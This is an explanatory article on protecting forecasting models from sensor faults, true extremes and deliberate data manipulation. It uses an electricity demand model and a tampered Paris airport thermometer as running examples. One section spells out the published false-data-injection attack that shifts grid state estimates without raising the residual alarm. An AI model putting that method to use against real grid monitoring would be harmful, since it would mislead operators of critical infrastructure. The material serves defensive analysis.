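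The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. When the classifier is wrong, this probability is at most one half, so the loss is at least log 2, or 0.69. An average loss of 0.07 therefore guarantees that about 90 percent of randomly perturbed copies are classified correctly, but it doesn't protect against someone who looks for the remaining 10 percent. The proposed training method searches for adversarial examples but gives the most damaging ones less weight. It improved resistance to random perturbations in experiments.

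### Consistency checks can miss coordinated changes

A company can check whether its measurements agree with one another instead of examining the model's errors. Electricity grid operators have done this for decades. A control centre receives more meter readings than it needs, works out the state of the grid that fits them best, and raises an alarm if the fit is poor.

In a simplified, linear model of the grid, the readings are

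z = Hx + e,

where z is the list of readings, x is the list of unknown quantities that describe the grid, H is a table of numbers that follows from the grid's layout, and e is the meters' errors. Least squares gives an estimate x̂. The *residual* is the length of z − Hx̂, the part of the readings that the estimate can't explain, and an alarm sounds if it exceeds a threshold τ.

For example, in a small grid with two power lines, one meter might measure line A, another line B, and a third the total.

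| Case | A (MW) | B (MW) | Total (MW) | Estimates of A and B (MW) | Residual (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct readings | 100 | 60 | 160 | 100 and 60 | 0 |
| Faulty total meter | 100 | 60 | 190 | 110 and 70 | 17.3 |
| Falsified A and total | 130 | 60 | 190 | 130 and 60 | 0 |

The faulty meter's reading is inconsistent with the other two, so it causes a large residual. The manipulator alters two readings consistently, so the control centre accepts a figure for line A that is 30 MW too high.

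Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that this works in any grid that uses the linear model. The attacker chooses an error c to introduce into the estimate and adds a = Hc to the readings. The estimate then moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the unexplained part is

(z + a) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂ + (a − Hc) = z − Hx̂.

The residual is unchanged, so if the original readings passed the check, the falsified ones do too, however large c is. Grid engineers already had methods for handling several bad readings that hide one another, as in masking, but these methods also relied on the residual to detect a problem.

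The attacker must know H, which grid operators usually keep secret, and must control enough meters. With m meters and n unknown quantities, any m − n + 1 meters are always enough, which means two in the small example. Sometimes far fewer are enough. In simulations of standard test grids with up to 300 connection points, an attacker who controlled the right four meters could introduce some error undetected. Introducing a chosen error into a chosen quantity usually took ten of the largest grid's 1,122 meters. An attacker with a random selection of meters needed many more. Controlling 30 percent of the meters gave about a 60 percent chance of success on the largest grid and 10 percent on one with 118 connection points.

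These simulations all used the linear model. Real power flows follow nonlinear equations, so the same falsified readings could leave some residual in a more exact model, and attackers would have to allow for that.

Protecting some of the meters makes the check useful again. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* shows that it is necessary and sufficient to protect a set of basic measurements, a smallest set that determines the whole state by itself. In the small grid, the meters on lines A and B are such a set. An attacker who can't alter either of them can shift the estimate only by falsifying the total, which then contradicts the sum of A and B. Protecting only the total isn't enough, because the attacker can add 30 MW to A and subtract 30 MW from B.

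Small changes can still go undetected. With a threshold of 10 MW, adding 17 MW to the total gives a residual of 9.8 MW, which is too small to trigger an alarm, but it raises the estimates of A and B by 5.7 MW each. Protected measurements limit how much damage an attacker can do without being detected, and that limit depends on how much ordinary meter error the threshold has to allow.

### Most alarms have natural causes

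Even a good detector of unusual readings may be poor at distinguishing manipulation from other anomalies, because manipulation is rare. Suppose a sensor network sends 1,000,000 readings, of which 1,000 are natural anomalies and 10 are manipulations. A detector that flags 90 percent of both, and only 0.1 percent of normal readings, would flag about 1,900 readings, of which 9 would be manipulations.

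| Kind of reading | Number | Flagged | Share of all alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 998,990 | 999 | 52.4% |
| Natural anomaly | 1,000 | 900 | 47.2% |
| Manipulation | 10 | 9 | 0.5% |

An operator who treats every alarm as an attack would be wrong about 1,899 times in 1,908. Even if the detector raised no false alarms on normal readings, only 9 of the remaining 909 alarms, or 1 percent, would be manipulations. Manipulations also make up 1 percent of all anomalies, detected or not, so an alarm provides no information about which kind of anomaly has occurred.

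The assumption that the detector catches 90 percent of manipulations is generous, because someone who forges a reading, unlike someone who mistypes one, can choose a value that looks normal, such as 26 °C. If the detector missed nine of the ten manipulations, only 1 of its 1,900 alarms would be for a manipulation.

The base rate of manipulation also depends on the sensor. If 1,000 of the million readings were manipulated, about a third of the alarms would come from manipulation. The thermometer at Charles de Gaulle was an ordinary sensor until people could win money from its readings. According to Insurance Journal, bets on the two days totaled about $1.4 million, more than double the usual amount for each. A company that estimates the rate of tampering from past records will underestimate it for a sensor that has only just become worth tampering with.

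### Evidence that separates the causes

Sorting alarms by cause requires information about how a reading came about, and most kinds of evidence rule out only some of the possibilities.

| Evidence | True rare event | Error | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sources nearby | Usually show it too | Show nothing | Show nothing, unless the attacker controls them |
| Timing | Follows the weather | Often follows a change in software or equipment | Often comes when it is most useful to somebody |
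| Gain | Somebody may profit by luck | Somebody may profit by luck | Somebody usually expects to profit |
| Inspection | Finds working equipment | May find a defect | May find traces of interference |

Comparing a thermometer with its neighbours is a good way to separate real weather from false readings. A warm air mass would normally have reached other stations around Paris too. But a broken thermometer would also have disagreed with its neighbours, so the comparison doesn't distinguish a fault from tampering.

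Insurance Journal quotes Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who reported the spikes, as saying that humidity dropped sharply at about the same time as the second temperature spike. Heating air from 16.9 to 21.9 °C without adding moisture lowers its relative humidity by about a quarter. If a separate sensor measured the humidity, the drop suggests that the air around the instruments did get warmer, which makes an electronic fault in the thermometer less likely. The heat could still have come from a hair dryer or from something innocent, such as an engine.

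Sources also have to be independent enough that one disturbance cannot affect them all. A heater beside a mast would warm both thermometers mounted on it, and two websites that copy their data from one station count as one source. On 19 April, Polymarket switched its Paris bets to the thermometer at another airport, Le Bourget. Critics quoted in Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026) objected that the market still depended on a single data provider.

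Timing points more directly to tampering in the Paris case. Both spikes came in the evening, when the day's high seemed settled and bets against it were cheap. Antena 3's *Metoda incredibilă prin care a fost manipulat un pariu pe meteo*, a Romanian account of the case, reports that the market's probability for 22 °C on 15 April rose from 0.1 to 95 percent in half an hour. If faults were equally likely at any hour, and four evening hours would have suited a bettor, two independent faults would have a 1 in 36 chance of both falling in those hours. But that figure overstates the evidence, because people investigate the spikes that change a daily high and ignore the rest.

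Cloudflare's engineers also relied on timing, and were misled when two failures happened at the same moment by coincidence and looked coordinated. They established the cause by tracing the errors to the feature file and replacing it, after which the service recovered. Replacing the file was in effect an experiment, which gives much stronger evidence than a pattern in time. No such experiment is possible for 15 April, because nobody can repeat that evening without the suspected heat source.

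A profitable bet is weak evidence of manipulation by itself, because any surprising temperature, natural or not, pays whoever happened to bet on it. The winning bet on 15 April paid about 180 times the stake. Its size is more suspicious, since NPR reports that it was 20 times larger than the trader's usual stake. The trader later deleted the account. None of this shows that the trader tampered with the thermometer. Many manipulations would also leave no betting record, such as a government falsifying satellite data to hide a storm.

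Physical inspection comes closest to distinguishing a fault from tampering. According to Antena 3, Météo-France filed its complaint after physical findings on one of its instruments and an analysis of the data. Météo-France hasn't published those findings, so outsiders can't judge how conclusive they are.

Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to strong evidence. In the example with 1,908 alarms, suppose a check of betting records finds something suspicious for half of the manipulations and 1 percent of the other alarms. This leaves 4.5 manipulations and 19 other alarms on average, so the share of manipulations rises from 0.5 to 19 percent. If a second, independent check has the same rates, the share rises to 92 percent. But only about two of the original ten manipulations pass both checks, so requiring strong proof means missing most of them. The calculation fails if the checks overlap,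 as checks for unusually large bets and for unusual betting volume might.

The power company doesn't need to know why a thermometer reading is wrong before it buys electricity for tomorrow. If a second thermometer shows that the true temperature is 22 °C, the right forecast is 1,020 MW whether the first one is broken or somebody has heated it. The cause matters afterwards, because a broken thermometer only needs repair, but tampering means the company also has to doubt other readings that looked normal and expect the next attempt to avoid whatever revealed this one.

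### Discarding a true extreme

The opposite mistake is to treat a real heatwave as an error or an attack. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 natural anomalies are true extremes and the others are errors. If the company discards every flagged reading, it loses 180 true extremes to remove 9 manipulations, or 20 for each manipulation. It also removes 720 errors, which may seem worth the loss, but it no longer has most of the hot-day records it needs to forecast a heatwave.

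Checks against a forecast are especially risky when the weather breaks records. A rule that rejected readings outside the range of ECMWF's uncorrected ensemble would have thrown out London's record temperature of July 2022, because every forecast in it was too cool.

How sure the company should be before rejecting a reading depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose the thermometer shows 41 °C, and the company thinks that the true temperature is either 41 °C or 22 °C. If it accepts a false reading, it buys 190 MW too much. If it rejects a true one, it buys 190 MW too little. Let p be the probability that the reading is false, and suppose that a missing megawatt costs four times as much as a surplus one. Rejecting the reading is cheaper only if

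p × 1 > (1 − p) × 4,

which means that p must exceed 80 percent. An alarm from the detector in the example would fall short of that. About half of its alarms are normal readings, and some of the anomalies are real extremes. The company could keep the reading, mark it as doubtful and look for a second source.

A strict rule for rejecting isolated readings gives an attacker another way to cause harm. To hide a heatwave, the attacker can leave the company's thermometer alone and lower the readings at the stations used to check it. The true reading of 41 °C then differs from all the neighbouring readings, so the company's check removes it.

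## Which protections work, and what do they cost?

A company that doubts a reading can replace it, compare it with other readings, make its model less sensitive, or decide without the model. The demand model's three strange readings are a convenient test of these options, assuming that the line is accurate for heatwaves.

### Clipping and range checks

| Rule | True 41 °C | 22 mistyped as 220 | 22 forged as 26 |
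|---|---|---|---|
| What the company wants | 1,210 MW | 1,020 MW | 1,020 MW |
| No protection | 1,210 MW | 3,000 MW | 1,060 MW |
| Clip at 35 °C | 1,150 MW | 1,150 MW | 1,060 MW |
| Clip at 45 °C | 1,210 MW | 1,250 MW | 1,060 MW |
| Reject above 50 °C, use average demand | 1,210 MW | 1,000 MW | 1,060 MW |

Clipping at 35 °C, the edge of the training range, brings the forecast after the typing error 1,850 MW closer to the true demand but makes the forecast for a true 41 °C day 60 MW too low. If a missing megawatt again costs four times as much as a surplus one, that shortfall costs as much as a 240 MW surplus. Clipping then lowers the total cost if there are fewer than about 7.7 (1,850 / 240) such hot days for every typing error. If a shortage meant a blackout and cost 50 times as much per megawatt as a surplus, clipping would add more cost on one hot day than it saved on one typing error.

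This calculation assumes that the company would buy 3,000 MW. If the control desk instead catches nine in ten forecasts that absurd but never questions one of 1,150 MW, the average surplus per typing error is 198 MW without clipping and 130 MW with it. Clipping then reduces the surplus by an average of only 68 MW per error, so it is worthwhile only if typing errors are at least 3.5 times as common as 41 °C days.

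The limit can be based on the local climate instead of the training data. Clipping at 45 °C doesn't change the heatwave forecast, but for each typing error it makes the forecast 100 MW less accurate than clipping at 35 °C does. If shortages still cost four times as much, the higher limit is better when there are more than about four hot days for every ten typing errors.

When a range check rejects the reading, the company needs a substitute. Average demand works well in the table only because 22 °C is close to the average temperature. If the clerk had typed 350 for 35, the same rule would give a forecast 150 MW too low.

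None of these rules changes the forecast for the forged 26 °C reading. A tighter limit wouldn't help either, because the company's data include plenty of genuine 26 °C days.

### Checking data against a schema and the past

A *schema* describes what a data file should contain. For the thermometer file, it might require one row per date, a temperature in °C between −40 and 50, and "NA" for a missing value. A program that compares each file with the schema stops the word "missing", the code −999, the 220 and a duplicated day before they reach the model. The program should check internal files too. After its outage, Cloudflare decided to check files generated by its own systems as strictly as user input.

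A schema lets through wrong values of the right kind, such as a 5 °C day recorded as 41 because it was reported in Fahrenheit. Comparing new data with past data can catch some of these errors. A 41 stands out in January, or on the day after a 6. Identical readings, to a tenth of a degree, on four days in a row suggest a stuck thermometer. Monthly averages can also reveal changes that look ordinary on any single day. If the average July temperature has a standard deviation of about 1.5 °C from year to year, adding 4 °C to every reading shifts that average by 2.7 standard deviations, while adding 4 °C on only one day barely changes it.

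Input checks also raise false alarms. Twenty independent checks that each flag 0.1 percent of good days will together flag about 2 percent of them, or about seven a year. A record heatwave will also trigger checks that compare readings with past values, so these checks should mark a reading as doubtful and leave the decision whether to use it to a later step.

Making a check less sensitive reduces false alarms but lets an attacker change the input more without being caught. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, measured the effect of such changes on a network that forecasts one customer's electricity use 12 hours ahead. The network's average error on unaltered data was about 46 kW. They then let an attacker change the input as long as no alarm went off. One detector, a small network that flags inputs it can't reconstruct, gave four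 or five false alarms a month, and the attacker still raised the average error to 225 kW. A simpler detector, which compares readings with earlier forecasts, gave only two or three false alarms a year and held the error to 108 kW. Anand and Pappas prefer the first detector because the attacker added less error per unit of change to the input. But the attacker could also make much larger changes without setting it off, and the company pays for the total error.

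Training records also need checks. Vassilev and colleagues describe a method that adds records one at a time and leaves out any that lower the model's accuracy. This would remove many typing errors, but it could also remove a real 41 °C day if the days used to measure accuracy include no heatwave. Robust regression had the same problem with the hot day.

### Several thermometers

The company could install three thermometers and use the median. If two show 21.8 and 22.1 °C and the third shows 220, the median is 22.1 and the forecast is 1,021 MW. The forecast is the same if someone heats the third thermometer to 26. In a real heatwave all three show about 41, and the forecast rises as it should. This is the only protection so far that works in all three cases.

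With 2k + 1 sensors, up to k can be bad and the median will still lie within the range of the good readings, however extreme the bad ones are. At least k + 1 readings are good, and the median has only k readings on either side of it, so the good readings can't all lie above it or all lie below it.

How much this helps depends on whether the sensors fail independently. If each thermometer is wrong on 1 percent of days, a company that relies on one is misled three or four days a year. If failures are independent, two or more out of three are wrong on only 0.03 percent of days, about once in nine years, and three or more out of five on 0.001 percent. But if a software fault also spoils all the readings at once on 0.1 percent of days, the risk that most readings are wrong rises to 0.13 percent with three thermometers and 0.10 percent with five. The extra two then reduce the risk very little.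 An attacker with the password to the system that collects the readings could also corrupt them all at once.

Redundancy requires extra equipment and maintenance, and it works only for quantities the company can measure more than once. The thermometers must also measure the same thing. A median of stations across a region would discard intense heat in one city, even if that city uses most of the power.

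### Declining to predict

A model can also *abstain*, returning no prediction when the input is too unlike its training data. This is worthwhile when the model's error is expected to cost more than doing without the model. Suppose that having an engineer make the forecast by hand costs the company as much as a 20 MW error. If engineers can guarantee that the slope of demand changes slowly, as in the earlier calculation, the line's error at 41 °C is at most 9 MW, and the company should use the line's forecast. At 220 °C the limit on the error is more than 8,500 MW, so the model should abstain. If the model abstained everywhere outside its training range, the company would get no forecast from it in any record heatwave.

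The model's own confidence is a poor basis for deciding when to abstain. The reserve-plant classifier is most confident at 220 °C, so a rule that abstains when confidence is low would accept that reading.

Abstention works as a way to divide work between a model and people. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing web pages that passes uncertain cases to security analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, researchers found 100 that someone had altered to fool the detector, mostly by simple means such as cropping or blurring an image. The analysts thus had to review 46 pages for each manipulated one. The count excludes attacks that made the detector confidently wrong, because those pages never reached the analysts.

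Deliberately altered inputs are harder to detect when the attacker knows about the detector. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which attacks evaded ten published detection methods, and a later result that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as building a model that resists them.

### Stopping, using a default or calling a person

After a check rejects a reading, the company still has to buy power for the next day. If the software stops, somebody will notice and no wrong forecast goes out, but everyone who uses the forecast loses it, and anyone who can send a bad file can shut the system down. Continuing with a default value also has risks, as with Cloudflare's bot score of zero.

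A default should reflect which error costs more. Raising it by 1 MW saves four units of cost on days when demand is higher and wastes one unit on days when demand is lower, so the default should be raised until demand exceeds it on only one day in five. If demand averages 1,000 MW with a standard deviation of 80 MW and roughly follows a bell curve, the best default is about 1,067 MW. On a 41 °C day, even this is 143 MW too low.

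The last good value is often a better default, but only for a short time. Stratigakos and Andrianesis (2025), in *Learning Data-Driven Uncertainty Set Partitions for Robust and Adaptive Energy Forecasting*, tested this standard industry practice on wind farms in New York State, with forecasts 15 minutes to four hours ahead. When each gap in the data lasted one 15-minute period, repeating the last measurement gave more accurate forecasts than any alternative they tried, and nearly as accurate as those made with complete data. The forecasts got considerably worse when gaps lasted 75 or 150 minutes on average.

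For longer gaps, it would be ideal to train a separate model for every combination of missing measurements, but 24 measurements would require about 17 million models. Stratigakos and Andrianesis instead searched for the few combinations that matter most and trained the model to adjust its weights when measurements are missing. With ten groups of combinations, their method was more accurate than repeating the last value in longer gaps and similarly accurate in short ones. It couldn't recover the lost information. In the harshest test, about two thirds of the measurements were missing at any time, and the error of the 15-minute forecast rose from 2.6 to about 8.1 percent. The gaps in these tests were also random, unlike those of a thermometer that fails in extreme heat.

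Switching to a simple backup model can sacrifice little accuracy. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) compared several forecasting models on unaltered sensor data. Chronos-2, a large pretrained model, predicted Beijing air quality and a wind turbine's output no better than repeating the latest value did. But a backup that repeats the latest value will also repeat a false one. For the power company, a backup based on the calendar would be safer because it doesn't use the thermometer. If temperatures within a month typically vary by 4 °C, leaving out the temperature adds an error of about 40 MW on a typical day and far more in a heatwave.

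Unlike a default, a person can telephone another weather station. Relying on a person suits a company with several hours to decide, but not software that must score a web request immediately. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, participants in a workshop held by NIST, the US standards institute, warned that automated attacks and failures of AI agents may unfold faster than people can respond. People also stop paying attention to a system that gives many false alarms.

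### Adversarial training and its price

These protections all work on the data or on what happens after a doubtful reading. *Adversarial training* changes the model. For each training record, the algorithm searches for the most damaging permitted change, then adjusts the model to give the right answer despite it:

minimise the average, over all training records, of [the largest loss that a permitted change can cause].

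On the demand line, one can work out the result. If each temperature may be off by up to 4 °C, the worst error for a record is

|original error| + 4 × |slope|.

A flatter line lowers the second term but fits ordinary days less well. Suppose actual demand scatters around the line with a standard deviation of 30 MW, and both temperature and scatter follow bell curves. The slope that minimises the average squared worst-case error is then 7.9 instead of 10. Raising a reading from 22 to 26 °C now moves the forecast by 31 MW instead of 40, but the typical error on ordinary days rises from 30 to about 35 MW. The forecast for a 41 °C day drops to 1,165 MW, which is 45 MW too low. A reading of 220 °C still produces a forecast of more than 2,500 MW.

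Adding random noise to the training data has a similar effect here. If the company adds random errors with a standard deviation of 4 °C to its training temperatures, least squares gives a slope of 10 × 8² / (8² + 4²) = 8.

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) measured how much performance image classifiers lose when they are protected, using 186 published models. Most of these had been published without a comparison with an ordinary network. The table shows averages. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes.

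| Images | Permitted change | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy lost against a matched ordinary network | Break-even share of attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points | 12% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 in total length | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points | 4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per value | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points | 35% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per value | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points | 15% |

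The last column is calculated from the others. If an attacker alters a share q of the images, and an ordinary network gets all of those wrong, adversarial training gains q × (accuracy under attack) on the altered images and loses (1 − q) × (accuracy lost) on the rest. On ImageNet, the gain equals the loss when q is 15 percent. Few systems face attacks on that many of their inputs, so adversarial training makes sense mainly where one successful attack does much more harm than one ordinary mistake.

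About half of Bunzel's matches use a related network because nobody has published figures for the exact one. With exact matches only, average losses range from 4.0 to 14.0 points. Newer models lose less, and on ImageNet the average accuracy of adversarially trained models rose from 62.6 percent for those published in 2019 to 77.4 percent for those published in 2024.

For other kinds of data, the effect of adversarial training on accuracy with unaltered inputs is less clear. In the electricity forecasts, Anand and Pappas found that it slightly reduced the error on unaltered data, from 48.2 to about 46 kW, on 50 test points. They attribute this to less overfitting. But the original model had not had the extra training, so more training on ordinary data might have helped as much. On road traffic, adversarial training raised the error on unaltered data by 5.6 percent and lowered the error under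 attack by 5.4 percent, which is a poor trade-off.

On a third dataset, daily births in the United States, the search that followed the model's gradient raised the error only from 379.1 to 380.3. A cruder attack that needed no access to the model, tested with the simpler detector, raised it to 922. A model trained against a weak search can therefore appear better protected than it is.

Adversarial training is the most common defence for models that use tabular data. The review by Dyrmishi and colleagues covers 18 studies of it and finds that it tends to lower accuracy on unaltered data. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) reports that retraining network-intrusion detectors on altered attacks cut the success rate of attacks from 56 to 25 percent, though the gain varied between attacks. Part of the gain may have come from letting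 the retrained detectors answer "adversarial" as well as "normal" or "attack". Altering the context rows of TabPFN v2 instead of its weights lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point, but only one group has tested this.

Vassilev and colleagues identify adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as three defences against evasion that have remained effective. The last two provide certificates of robustness. All three reduce accuracy and require extra computing time.

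### Do the gains carry over?

A company can't train a model against every disturbance, so it matters whether protection against one also helps with others. In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to recognise traffic signs and tested them on simulated bad weather. The table shows the networks' accuracy in the heaviest rain.

| Training | Accuracy in the heaviest rain |
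|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, small changes to each pixel | 54.0% |
| AugMix, a mixture of standard image edits | 29.7% |
| Realistic heavy rain, chosen at random | 59.2% |
| Realistic heavy rain, chosen to do most harm | 62.8% |
| Realistic milder rain, chosen to do most harm | 70.2% |

Adversarial training on pixels made the networks slightly worse in rain. Training on realistic rain helped, but milder rain helped more than heavy rain, even though the test used the heaviest rain. This would have been hard to predict from the training design, so a company has to test such choices on separate data.

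Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, tested 21 kinds of attack on images, including small pixel changes, artificial snow, fog and blur. They took a network already trained against small pixel changes, trained it a little more on one kind of attack at a time, and measured its resistance to the others. More training on small pixel changes helped against most other kinds, but training on most of the other kinds made the network easier to fool with small pixel changes. Across all the pairs, the total losses exceeded the total gains. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) likewise found that protection against one natural change to an image mostly did not carry over to others, apart from a little between kinds of noise and changes in brightness.

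The tests by Windmann and colleagues are more relevant to the power company because they used sensor data and eight realistic sensor faults, including drift, spikes, frozen readings, gaps and timing errors. Adversarial training and training with random noise helped most on datasets where false values did the most damage. On road traffic data, where frozen and missing readings did the most damage, training on other simulated sensor faults worked best. No method was best on every dataset. Models with the smallest error on clean data could also get much worse when a sensor failed, so a company that chooses its model by accuracy on clean data may pick a fragile one.

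Windmann and colleagues tested one fault at a time and set each fault's strength by a common standard rather than by how often it occurs in practice. They recommend that a company repeat the test with faults recorded in its own system. A power company that has kept its rejected readings already has the data to do this.

### What official rules ask

For high-risk systems, the European Union's AI Act addresses accidents and attacks in separate paragraphs of one article. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently. Under paragraph 4, they must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", for example through redundancy, backups and fail-safe plans. Developers of systems that keep learning after release must also limit feedback loops, in which biased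 outputs become new inputs.

Paragraph 5 requires resilience against unauthorised people who try to change a system's use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned data, poisoned pretrained components and adversarial examples.

Taking the median of three thermometer readings would help satisfy both paragraphs. A true heatwave is neither a fault nor an attack, so it fits neither paragraph and seems to fall under the general duty to perform consistently. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems and shortcomings in the Act's provisions on both subjects.

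These duties do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review lists critical infrastructure among the uses affected. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives a start date of 2 August 2028. A demand forecast would count as high-risk if it served as a safety component in supplying electricity, but might not if it only guided purchases.

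In the United States, the NIST terminology by Vassilev and colleagues, published in March 2025, is voluntary. For predictive models, it sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by what the attacker wants, knows and can do. An attacker may want to make the model useless for everyone, cause particular errors or extract private information. The forged 26 is an evasion attack meant to cause a particular error. For each class of attack, the terminology lists defences and their limits, but it lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept.

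The document covers only attacks, so it has no guidance for the company on the typing error or the heatwave. NIST may fill part of that gap. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to add a part on attacks against AI systems to its guide to handling security incidents, and is considering a second part on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended behaviour.
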